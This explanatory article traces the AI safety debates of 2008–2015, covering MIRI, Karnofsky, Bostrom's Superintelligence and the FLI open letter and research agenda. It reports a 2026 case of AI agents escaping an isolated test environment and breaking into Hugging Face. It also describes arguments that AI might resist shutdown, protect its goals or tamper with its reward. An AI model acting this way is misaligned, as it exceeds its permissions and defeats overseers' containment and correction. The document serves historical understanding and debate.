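# Why AI Researchers Disagree about Long-Term AI Safety: The Debates around 2015 and What Became of Them

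## What the dispute is about

Long-term AI safety is research meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems much more capable than today's under human control and acting as people intend. For years it interested only a small circle of philosophers, programmers and donors. Around 2015 it reached mainstream AI research, and leading researchers disagreed publicly about whether it deserved their time. Some thought the danger was remote or the reasoning behind it mistaken. Others preferred to work on near-term harms, which existing AI systems cause or could soon cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, accidents and job losses. Critics from outside computer science wondered why so many of the people worried about long-term danger were wealthy technologists, and who would control a very capable machine if the safety research succeeded.

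People often confuse three questions in this dispute: whether the danger is real, whether work on it is useful now, and whose interests that work serves. Answering one does not settle the other two.

### The people and organisations

AI researchers in universities and companies stood on both sides. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, expected control to become as central to AI as containment is to nuclear fusion. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, called talk of runaway machine intelligence "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". He later agreed that people should think about the problem and design precautions. The blogger Scott Alexander collected these remarks in his May 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He concluded that the two camps disagreed less about when human-level AI would arrive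 than about when to start preparing for it.

Three small organisations did much of the early work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, worked on the mathematics of safe smarter-than-human AI, using more formal logic and philosophy than most machine-learning researchers do. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group in Boston led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, organised the January 2015 open letter that drew mainstream researchers into the subject.

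These were tiny operations. Open Philanthropy's August 2015 survey, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put MIRI's 2014 revenue at about $1.2 million and the Oxford institute's annual budget at about £700,000. Google had bought one AI company, DeepMind, for about $500 million in 2014. So the scarce resources that critics complained about in 2015 were mostly attention, reputation and the time of able researchers.

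No single institute backed the scholars of technology and society (sociologists, historians, lawyers and others who study how people make technologies and who benefits). Many of their objections would still apply even if every technical claim about future AI were true.

### Six claims

Anyone who wants to devote a career or a grant to long-term AI safety has to accept something like the following six claims, and a critic can reject any one of them.

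1. *AI that outperforms humans at most tasks is possible.* A few critics deny this outright.
2. *It may come within decades.* Many researchers in 2015 answered that nobody could see a route from the programs of the day to general intelligence.
3. *It would be dangerous by default*, that is, unless somebody takes deliberate steps to make it safe. Critics reply that engineers will build in safety as they go, or that intelligent machines would have no reason to seek power.
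4. *People can do useful work on the problem beforehand.* Against this, one can hold that nobody can secure a machine whose design nobody knows.
5. *That work deserves resources that could go elsewhere.* Here critics point to people whom existing systems already harm.
6. *Society would use a technical solution as intended.* Political critics expect whoever owns the controllable machine to use it for their own ends.

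A critic can therefore accept the danger and still reject the research. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for the danger into six premises: by 2070, powerful AI systems that plan will become feasible; people will have strong incentives to build them; safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; some of the unsafe ones will seek power; they will end up disempowering nearly all of humanity; and that will be an existential catastrophe. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so the probabilities multiply, and somebody who gave every premise 60 per cent would get just under 5 per cent. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. But he doesn't address which interventions could lower the risk or how they compare with work on other problems, so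 a reader could accept all six premises and still have no reason to fund MIRI.

Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, two senior AI researchers, took nearly that position in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2015. Even if they judged the risk of losing control of AI to be "very small and far in the future", they wanted computer scientists to keep investigating it. They put more weight on software bugs, cyberattacks, misunderstood instructions, clumsy handovers between people and machines, and the effect of automation on wages. Open Philanthropy was friendlier to the research but still worried that it might be wasted. If the largest risks were decades away, other people might do the important work later, when they could see the problem better. Open Philanthropy leaned towards starting anyway, because a research field takes years to grow and some of the work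 would also help with nearer problems.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk, found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morals. This fits the dispute among technologists, but a technology podcast is a poor source for the views of people whose objections concern class or power.

### Why a capable machine might be dangerous

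*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual loss-of-control story roughly as follows. People give a system a faulty statement of what they want, notice the fault and try to correct it. The system resists, and by then it has become far more capable than they are.

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want, even when they state it incompletely. Dietterich and Horvitz illustrate it with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. If the software scores only travel time, it will choose 125 miles an hour over 60 and give no weight to a pedestrian in the road. The passenger cares about pedestrians but saw no need to mention them. A programmer can add penalties for hitting people, speeding and terrifying the passenger, but has to anticipate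 each omission. More capable software can make the problem worse because it searches more widely and finds more of the gaps. Dietterich and Horvitz want the system to work out what most people would consider reasonable, and to stop and ask when it is unsure.

Small versions of the problem turn up in experiments. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an artificial agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that such failures grow into catastrophes, because modern language models take instructions in ordinary language and have a good grasp of what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible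 reasons.

That is weak evidence, because a good answer to a hypothetical question shows that a system understands people, not how it will act. As Open Philanthropy had pointed out in 2015, the worry was that a very intelligent system would understand people and pursue a flawed goal anyway. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an incident from 2026 in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on security tests, supposedly in isolation. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident falls far short of the catastrophe Carlsmith describes, but it shows capable systems doing what nobody intended.

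The argument that an AI might resist being switched off rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives" that appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent with a future goal is more likely to reach it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. The agent is also more likely to reach the goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to stop people from changing the goal. Bostrom adds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a machine's intelligence is no guarantee that it will be kind.

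Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would care so little about what people lose that they would accept disempowering everyone to reach their goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate position. In his formal model, which treats an agent's final goals as if they were picked at random, power does help with most goals. But in many situations nobody can tell which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals, so the theory predicts nothing there. It predicts better for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case that worries people most.

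The faster AI improves, the less time people would have to notice and repair a mistake. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that this improvement could be rapid. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual activities would design better machines than humans can, and those would design better ones again. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He favored building such a machine, and opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on doing so early.

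In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists knew about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms, though they allowed for significant jumps. By September 2026 Horvitz had co-written a paper with Chan and others, who consider an explosion possible and want governments to prepare for one. They argue that better AI systems add to the research workforce, while each further improvement gets harder to find. A number called *r* measures the balance between these two effects once AI does all the research. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and accelerates above 1. Estimates from past data for three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

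An intelligence explosion faces many possible obstacles. Training runs can take three months or more, and if experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle this. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, so the count is a poor guide to opinion in the field.

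The possibility of an intelligence explosion matters most to the claim that people should work on safety in advance. If AI improves slowly, engineers can fix problems as they arise. Carlsmith puts little weight on a sudden takeoff but still finds the danger substantial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found more evidence than a year earlier, but still too little to determine whether present capabilities would scale up to a loss of control.

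### Why a small chance might be enough

Expected-value reasoning multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size, so a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain but modest one. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives a famous example. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives a century, the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save an expected 10<sup>8</sup> (a hundred million) lives. By this calculation, hardly any other good cause can compete.

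Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the tiny reduction in risk is in fact a gigantic one. To have even a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of lasting a billion years, humanity must survive ten million centuries, which requires a risk below about two in a million in each of them. Many people who accept the argument put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. According to a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, pessimists should therefore value reducing risk less than optimists do. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect only about five more centuries, so removing all of this century's risk is worth at most five times the value of one century. Bostrom's figures still hold if the risk is high now and will soon fall to a permanently low level, but that is a large assumption to make about the next billion years.

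None of this is needed at Carlsmith's odds of five per cent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, which his argument does not require, those odds would mean 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. But a donor needs to know how much their money would reduce the danger. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces it, so the calculation still depends on whether useful work is possible beforehand.

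### If the research succeeds

An AI system that reliably does what its user intends can still cause harm if the user intends harm. In 2015, Open Philanthropy listed weapons and social control among the possible uses of advanced AI and noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not made them a major focus. Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy and then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, thought that AI's power to upset relations between states, including nuclear deterrence, might be among the most serious and least studied risks. He later became the head of Anthropic, one of the companies now building advanced AI.

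## 2008 to 2014: an idea from outside the field

Some of the founders of AI had thought about losing control of their machines. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that computers would probably overtake their inventors, and that people should then "expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Herbert Simon, who attended the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College, said people would have to keep a computer's goals in line with their own, but doubted this would be difficult.

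Researchers then stopped asking about machines that could outthink everyone. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) attributes this to the field's failures. Programs that worked in the laboratory were useless outside it, "AI" became an embarrassing label, and researchers retreated to narrower problems such as vision and speech. While they were struggling to make a robot pick up a ball, they had little reason to worry about superintelligent machines.

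That left the question to outsiders. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main founder of the Singularity Institute, had both belonged to an online discussion group run by the Extropians, who hoped that technology would abolish death and let people upload their minds into computers. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a best-seller, *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted that humans would merge with machines. So computer scientists usually came across the danger of advanced AI alongside strange ideas like these. Bostrom thought that academics had avoided the subject because they were afraid of looking like cranks.

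### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. Horvitz had known Good, who liked to call his own ideas "partly baked", and was struck that people outside the field were now studying Good's paper like scripture. He wanted to know whether researchers could do anything in advance, even if the scenarios were improbable. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Thomas Dietterich, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who all took part in the public dispute of 2015.

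The panel talked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. The chairs chose the place partly because of that meeting, but they thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had just been through a moratorium on some of their experiments because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers were disappointed by how slowly theirs was moving.

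Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help estimate how likely one was. The group that had studied the long term advised researchers to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable.

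Most of the other advice concerned nearer-term problems. The panel wanted AI methods that protect privacy, and machines that can explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly. It worried about malware that learns about its victims. It also asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused losses that nobody had foreseen.

The advice about the long term is not very consistent. If nobody had defined an intelligence explosion clearly enough to estimate its probability, scientists had little basis for reassuring the public about it. Horvitz and Selman's interim report doesn't explain why the panel was comfortable. Khatchadourian lists some of the doubts: nobody knew whether intelligence could keep growing, whether a machine could skip the slow process of learning from experience, or whether a program could rewrite itself without breaking. These are good reasons for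 uncertainty, but they don't show that the danger is small. David McAllester, who headed the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty of fifty safe years. Selman remembered the general attitude as "it's all academic".

The panel had a successor, a long-running review of AI and its effects based at Stanford. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, named for that project, Horvitz traces it back to the panel's work in 2008 and 2009.

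### A sceptical donor

Meanwhile, people who took the danger seriously were arguing about whether the Singularity Institute was helping. Its most thorough critic was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy. In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), he called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but he considered the Institute a poor place to donate.

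A year later he argued the point with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Institute. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Karnofsky compares the Institute's research to trying to design Facebook before the internet. Tallinn put the chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone in double digits. He said he felt like a man with a terminal disease who would rather try something premature than do nothing, or like someone defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, wasn't sure there was a bomb. He said that if there was one, it might look nothing like what people imagined, and attempts to defuse it might set it off.

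Karnofsky set out his full case in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals suit human beings. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that it had succeeded, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if anyone switched on an AI built on the theory. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs, or in their definition of "secure". By the Institute's own reasoning, a small error in a superintelligent machine could be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment first.

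Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build advanced AI as a tool than as an agent. Google Maps is a tool in his sense because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best route and then drive it. He saw no reason why a very capable AI could not stop after the calculation, and he thought such a tool might even help people design a safe agent later. Nearly all software already worked this way, he thought, so by concentrating on agents the Institute was, if anything, adding to the danger. He also gave odds of over 90 per cent that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless, perhaps because specialised AI would change the world first.

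The organisation also troubled Karnofsky. It had few impressive endorsements, it avoided tests of its abilities, and its supporters seemed to believe without much evidence that they were more rational than other people. In 2009 a thief had taken $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than donating.

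Many supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, given the stakes. He rejected this as a case of Pascal's Mugging, in which someone gets money from you by promising an enormous reward that you can't rule out. The name came from the Institute, and Yudkowsky rejected the argument as well. In January 2014 the two men discussed Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, an early version of the calculation about future lives. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, they agreed that the calculation could not settle where to give money, because it leaves out whether other people are already working on a problem.

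Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, read a draft and thought Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never answered clearly. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that he had phoned the Institute's advisers after his appointment, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

Yudkowsky defended the focus on agents, replying that a "tool" sounds safer in English but the mathematics of a safe one is not much easier to get right. A systems administrator added that once a program answers a question reliably, systems administrators let it act on the answer with as little human input as possible. This was a good prediction of what companies would do. The OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, for example, were agents. By 2016 Karnofsky himself thought that with reinforcement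 learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, it might be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool.

### Five people in a room

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser of MIRI, as the Institute was now called. He brought Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. In the transcript MIRI (2014) released, Karnofsky explains that the three of them kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what that strategy was.

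MIRI also published a summary of twelve disagreements, which Steinhardt drafted and Yudkowsky amended wherever he thought it misrepresented him. Several concerned what advanced AI would be like. Steinhardt expected statistical methods, which learn from data, to go further than formal logic. Yudkowsky wanted a system with explicit goals that people could inspect, because a system that has behaved well so far may not continue to do so. His example was an AI told to maximise smiling faces that fills the universe with pictures of them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought people could build a machine that only answers questions, and could look inside it without much trouble. Yudkowsky thought both would be hard.

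In the transcript, Yudkowsky explains why he distrusts testing. If someone draws 1,000 items from a well-mixed barrel and finds no fault, he is happy to bet on the next one. But when a program that has passed 10,000 simulations is released into the real world, the situations it meets no longer come from the same barrel. A superintelligent program would face situations that nobody could have included in the tests, and if it could also rewrite its own code, one bad change might alter its purpose permanently. Steinhardt thought that a system relying so blindly on past success would not work well. Yudkowsky replied that human brains work, even though they too are just what worked the last few million times.

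Later events support each side on different points. The capable systems of the 2020s came out of statistical learning, as Steinhardt expected, and they handle everyday human concepts well. But engineers find it hard to tell what happens inside them. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), Karnofsky conceded that he had once guessed transparency would be achievable, but that deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, seemed to make it extremely hard.

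The remaining disagreements were about timing and getting other people to help. Karnofsky wanted to leave the hardest problems until better AI tools could help with them, while Yudkowsky feared that by then there would be no time left. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind safety, but Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Steinhardt and Amodei wanted to describe the problems to academics in plain English and let them work out the mathematics, but Yudkowsky believed MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else could take it over.

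### Steinhardt and Muehlhauser

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser discussed this last question in January 2014, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published as a paraphrase. Muehlhauser blamed "inferential distance", the number of steps in the argument from what a listener already believes to the conclusion. Steinhardt thought that cultural distance and poor communication might be bigger obstacles.

He would have argued, without appealing to superintelligence, that badly engineered systems cause harm and people rely more on autonomous systems every year, so engineers need to learn how to rule out unacceptable errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked the approach, he said, because researchers might use it to justify work of almost no value.

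Steinhardt also advised MIRI to start with present systems and work up to the more complex ones of a few decades ahead. Muehlhauser objected that the most complex systems might pose a different kind of problem. Engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, but a self-improving machine of human ability might not let them. Steinhardt had already admitted that methods for the easy problems might not carry over to the hard ones, but he still thought it was better to start with the easy ones.

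They disagreed less about what to study. MIRI was known for its work on decision theory, the mathematics of how an agent should choose. Steinhardt said he couldn't persuade AI researchers that it mattered to safety because he himself didn't think it was likely to matter. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, suspected that program synthesis, the automatic writing of software to meet a precise specification, might be more useful. Steinhardt pointed out that researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets its specification. The hard part was writing a specification that captured what people wanted, and few worked on it because nobody had a promising approach or a good way to measure progress. This problem is close to value alignment, and he had reached it from ordinary software engineering.

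Muehlhauser replied that the researchers he met had no good reasons for rejecting the arguments, because they had never studied them. One would say that AI was 300 years away, admit to having read nothing on the subject, and show no interest in starting. He said they were experts in some narrow part of AI but not in its future.

Steinhardt didn't find this so unreasonable. He argued that even the best long-range forecasters have a terrible record, and that a researcher who can see the next fundamental problem will work on it whether human-level AI is 20 or 100 years off. Muehlhauser answered that somebody who expects AI in more than 150 years should perhaps be working on biosecurity. Steinhardt agreed that such estimates should affect which field a researcher chooses, but thought they should hardly affect which problems to work on within it. He thought academics would join in if somebody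 showed them a well-defined next problem, even if they didn't accept that self-improving AI would reshape the planet. He disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website but still considered safety really important.

Muehlhauser was trying to recruit people, and his evidence was anecdotal. There were exceptions: the AAAI panel had spent months on the subject, and Etzioni had once written a short paper on it and decided that it was too remote to think about productively. But Karnofsky formed much the same impression after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. Steinhardt's advice was also taken up later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with Amodei and others in 2016, presented the subject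 as a list of engineering problems.

### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) grew out of one chapter of a planned book on existential risks. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help and protect them, but put off learning how to tame owls until they have found an egg. Bostrom argues that working out how to control a superintelligent machine may take longer than building one, so people should start on control first. He also writes that many points in the book are probably wrong, though he doesn't know which.

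The book became a New York Times best-seller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

Many AI researchers found all this exasperating. A philosopher, a physicist and a car maker were warning the world about robots that could barely open doors. Newspapers turned a speculative argument into headlines about doom. The field had suffered for its early promises, and anyone who remembered that had reason to dislike grand claims about AI, whether hopeful or frightening. Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Others thought the fuss drew attention from the benefits and moral problems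 of existing systems. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, considered it a religion with an end of days rather than a debate about technology.

The researchers knew the technology far better than Hawking or Musk did, but that did not make their forecasts reliable. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that building a machine able to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that captioned photographs. Poggio replied that it did not understand what it saw. When Bostrom polled AI researchers, the median answer was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050, so Feigenbaum's "eons" was not the common view among those who replied.

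Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release and thought it explained more clearly what MIRI had been saying for years. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that value alignment was a real problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak to him. None of the critics used his distinction between tools and agents, which he had thought was probably the experts' unspoken objection. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky explains that he had assumed for years that somebody had a good answer to MIRI but wasn't bothering to give it. He now concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI.

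This weakens one argument against the danger, that experts had been silent about it, but doesn't show that the danger is real. Karnofsky acknowledged that he might have been wrong to change his mind. He had begun a formal investigation for GiveWell in January 2014, but paused it when he heard about an upcoming conference on the subject, where he hoped to learn what the experts thought.

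## January 2015: the conference, the open letter and the research programme

The conference that Karnofsky was waiting for took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, paid for it. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part.

The institute wanted the people building AI to meet experts in economics, law and ethics, and to work out with them which research would help. Its scientific committee included three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Stuart Russell, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel. The conference programme, which the institute later put online in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had sessions on jobs, on the law, and on how and when somebody might build human-level AI. Musk,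 Bostrom, Tallinn and Selman spoke at another session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky sat on its panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind.

The institute kept reporters out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly. It later published many of the participants' names and slides.

### What the letter asked for

On 11 January the institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It is four paragraphs long and mild in tone. The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and would increasingly affect society. They thought its benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They wanted researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and thought this work could start at once.

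The letter's closest thing to a warning is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls". It does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and it does not ask anyone to slow down. In 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

The open letter had over 70 signatories on its first day, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. It had nearly 7,000 by the time AI Magazine, the AAAI's journal, reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its winter issue. The Future of Life Institute's annual report put the total above 8,600, and the institute's online counter has since reached 11,251.

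These totals are weak evidence of expert opinion, because anyone could sign online. The magazine's editor noted that the signatories included artists, film-makers and students. The early names are more interesting, and include Yudkowsky and Bostrom as well as three leaders of deep learning, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Etzioni also signed, despite his complaint about a "Frankenstein complex". LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni are missing from the conference photograph, which suggests that the letter drew support from beyond the meeting.

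### The headlines

The BBC called its story *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. Nick Statt's story for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave humanity. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Popular Science accused both outlets of frightening readers with a letter the outlets had barely looked into. Neither story quoted any of the researchers who wrote the letter.

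Selman told the magazine that one purpose of the letter was to calm this kind of hysteria. He worried more about problems such as a mortgage company's software digging too deep into an applicant's data. He thought runaway AI deserved the attention of "a few people", who might first work out whether it was possible. He also doubted that more computing power would make a system explosively more capable, because the difficulty of many problems grows exponentially with their size. The institute later gave him $24,950, one of its smallest grants, to study what this implies for AI.

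"Rein in" was wrong, since nobody had pledged to restrain research. But the reporters had grounds for the link with catastrophe, because the institute's stated purpose was to reduce existential risks and the research document attached to the letter discussed superintelligence. A few days later Musk announced a large donation and spoke of scenarios in which civilisation does not recover. Popular Science then added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, or underestimated how worried Musk was. The Christian Science Monitor reported the gift under the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

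### The research priorities document

The document attached to the letter has the same title and is much longer. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute drafted it with help from people at the conference and later published it as an article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The document has a short-term part and a long-term part.

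Russell, Dewey and Tegmark began the short-term part with economics, asking which jobs machines would take over first and what would happen to the wages of less-skilled people. They warned that the resulting inequality might fall along lines of race, class and gender, and suggested research on remedies such as a basic income. The section on law and ethics covers privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for accidents. They wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved.

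The rest of the short-term part is about robustness, meaning that a system reliably behaves as people intend. It covers four technical problems.

- *Verification* ("Did I build the system right?") is proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Engineers had done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, to give a strong guarantee against crashes.
- *Validity* ("Did I build the right system?") is making sure that a system which meets its requirements does nothing unwanted. A robot vacuum cleaner with orders to collect as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.
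- *Security* is keeping outsiders from manipulating the system. The Heartbleed bug, for instance, let attackers read private data from the memory of web servers.
- *Control* ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?") is letting people intervene after the system has started running. A self-driving car, for example, needs a safe way to hand the wheel back to its driver.

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can do harm, either because the real world doesn't satisfy φ or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The vacuum cleaner had the wrong ψ, since its owner wanted a clean floor. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial". Steinhardt had made much the same point to MIRI a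 year earlier.

### The same problems in the long term

The long-term part is about machines that can learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most mental tasks. Russell and his co-authors argued that a non-negligible chance of such machines was enough to justify a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also noted that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

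The Rutherford story shows that a great expert can be wrong, but predictions of breakthroughs that never came are just as easy to find. The insurance comparison is better, though homeowners know roughly how often houses burn down and that the insurer will pay. In 2015 nobody knew how likely the danger from AI was, or whether the research would help if the danger arose.

Russell and colleagues then revisited the four problems. Verification gets harder when a system can rewrite itself. Ideally, the system would prove that each new version is safe before switching to it. But Kurt Gödel proved that no sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system can prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies on proofs has no obvious way to establish that an equally powerful successor's proofs are trustworthy.

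The long-term version of validity is value alignment. Russell and colleagues thought it might be impractical to write down everything people care about, since no one was close to being able to turn even a body of law into a precise goal. A machine might instead learn what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Training by reward has its own problem, because a capable system may find it easier to tamper with the reward signal than to do the job.

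On security, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" proposed research on "containers" for AI systems whose behaviour cannot be trusted. Computer security usually deals with attackers outside the system, but here the attacker might be the AI inside the container. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had been running in an environment that was supposed to be isolated in this way.

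On control, Russell and colleagues took up Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that a system might resist being switched off, and wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would lack this tendency. The idea came from a paper by MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, so a document that the president of the AAAI had endorsed now discussed ideas from outside the field alongside road safety and software bugs.

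### How people who disagreed could sign

Signatories did not have to say how likely superintelligence was or when it might come. The case for the long-term research is conditional. The passage on intelligence explosions quotes the AAAI panel's scepticism about them, and Russell and colleagues suggest that researchers might either extend or criticise MIRI's work. A sceptic could read the agenda as ordinary software engineering with some harmless speculation at the end, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky could see their own concerns under each of the four headings.

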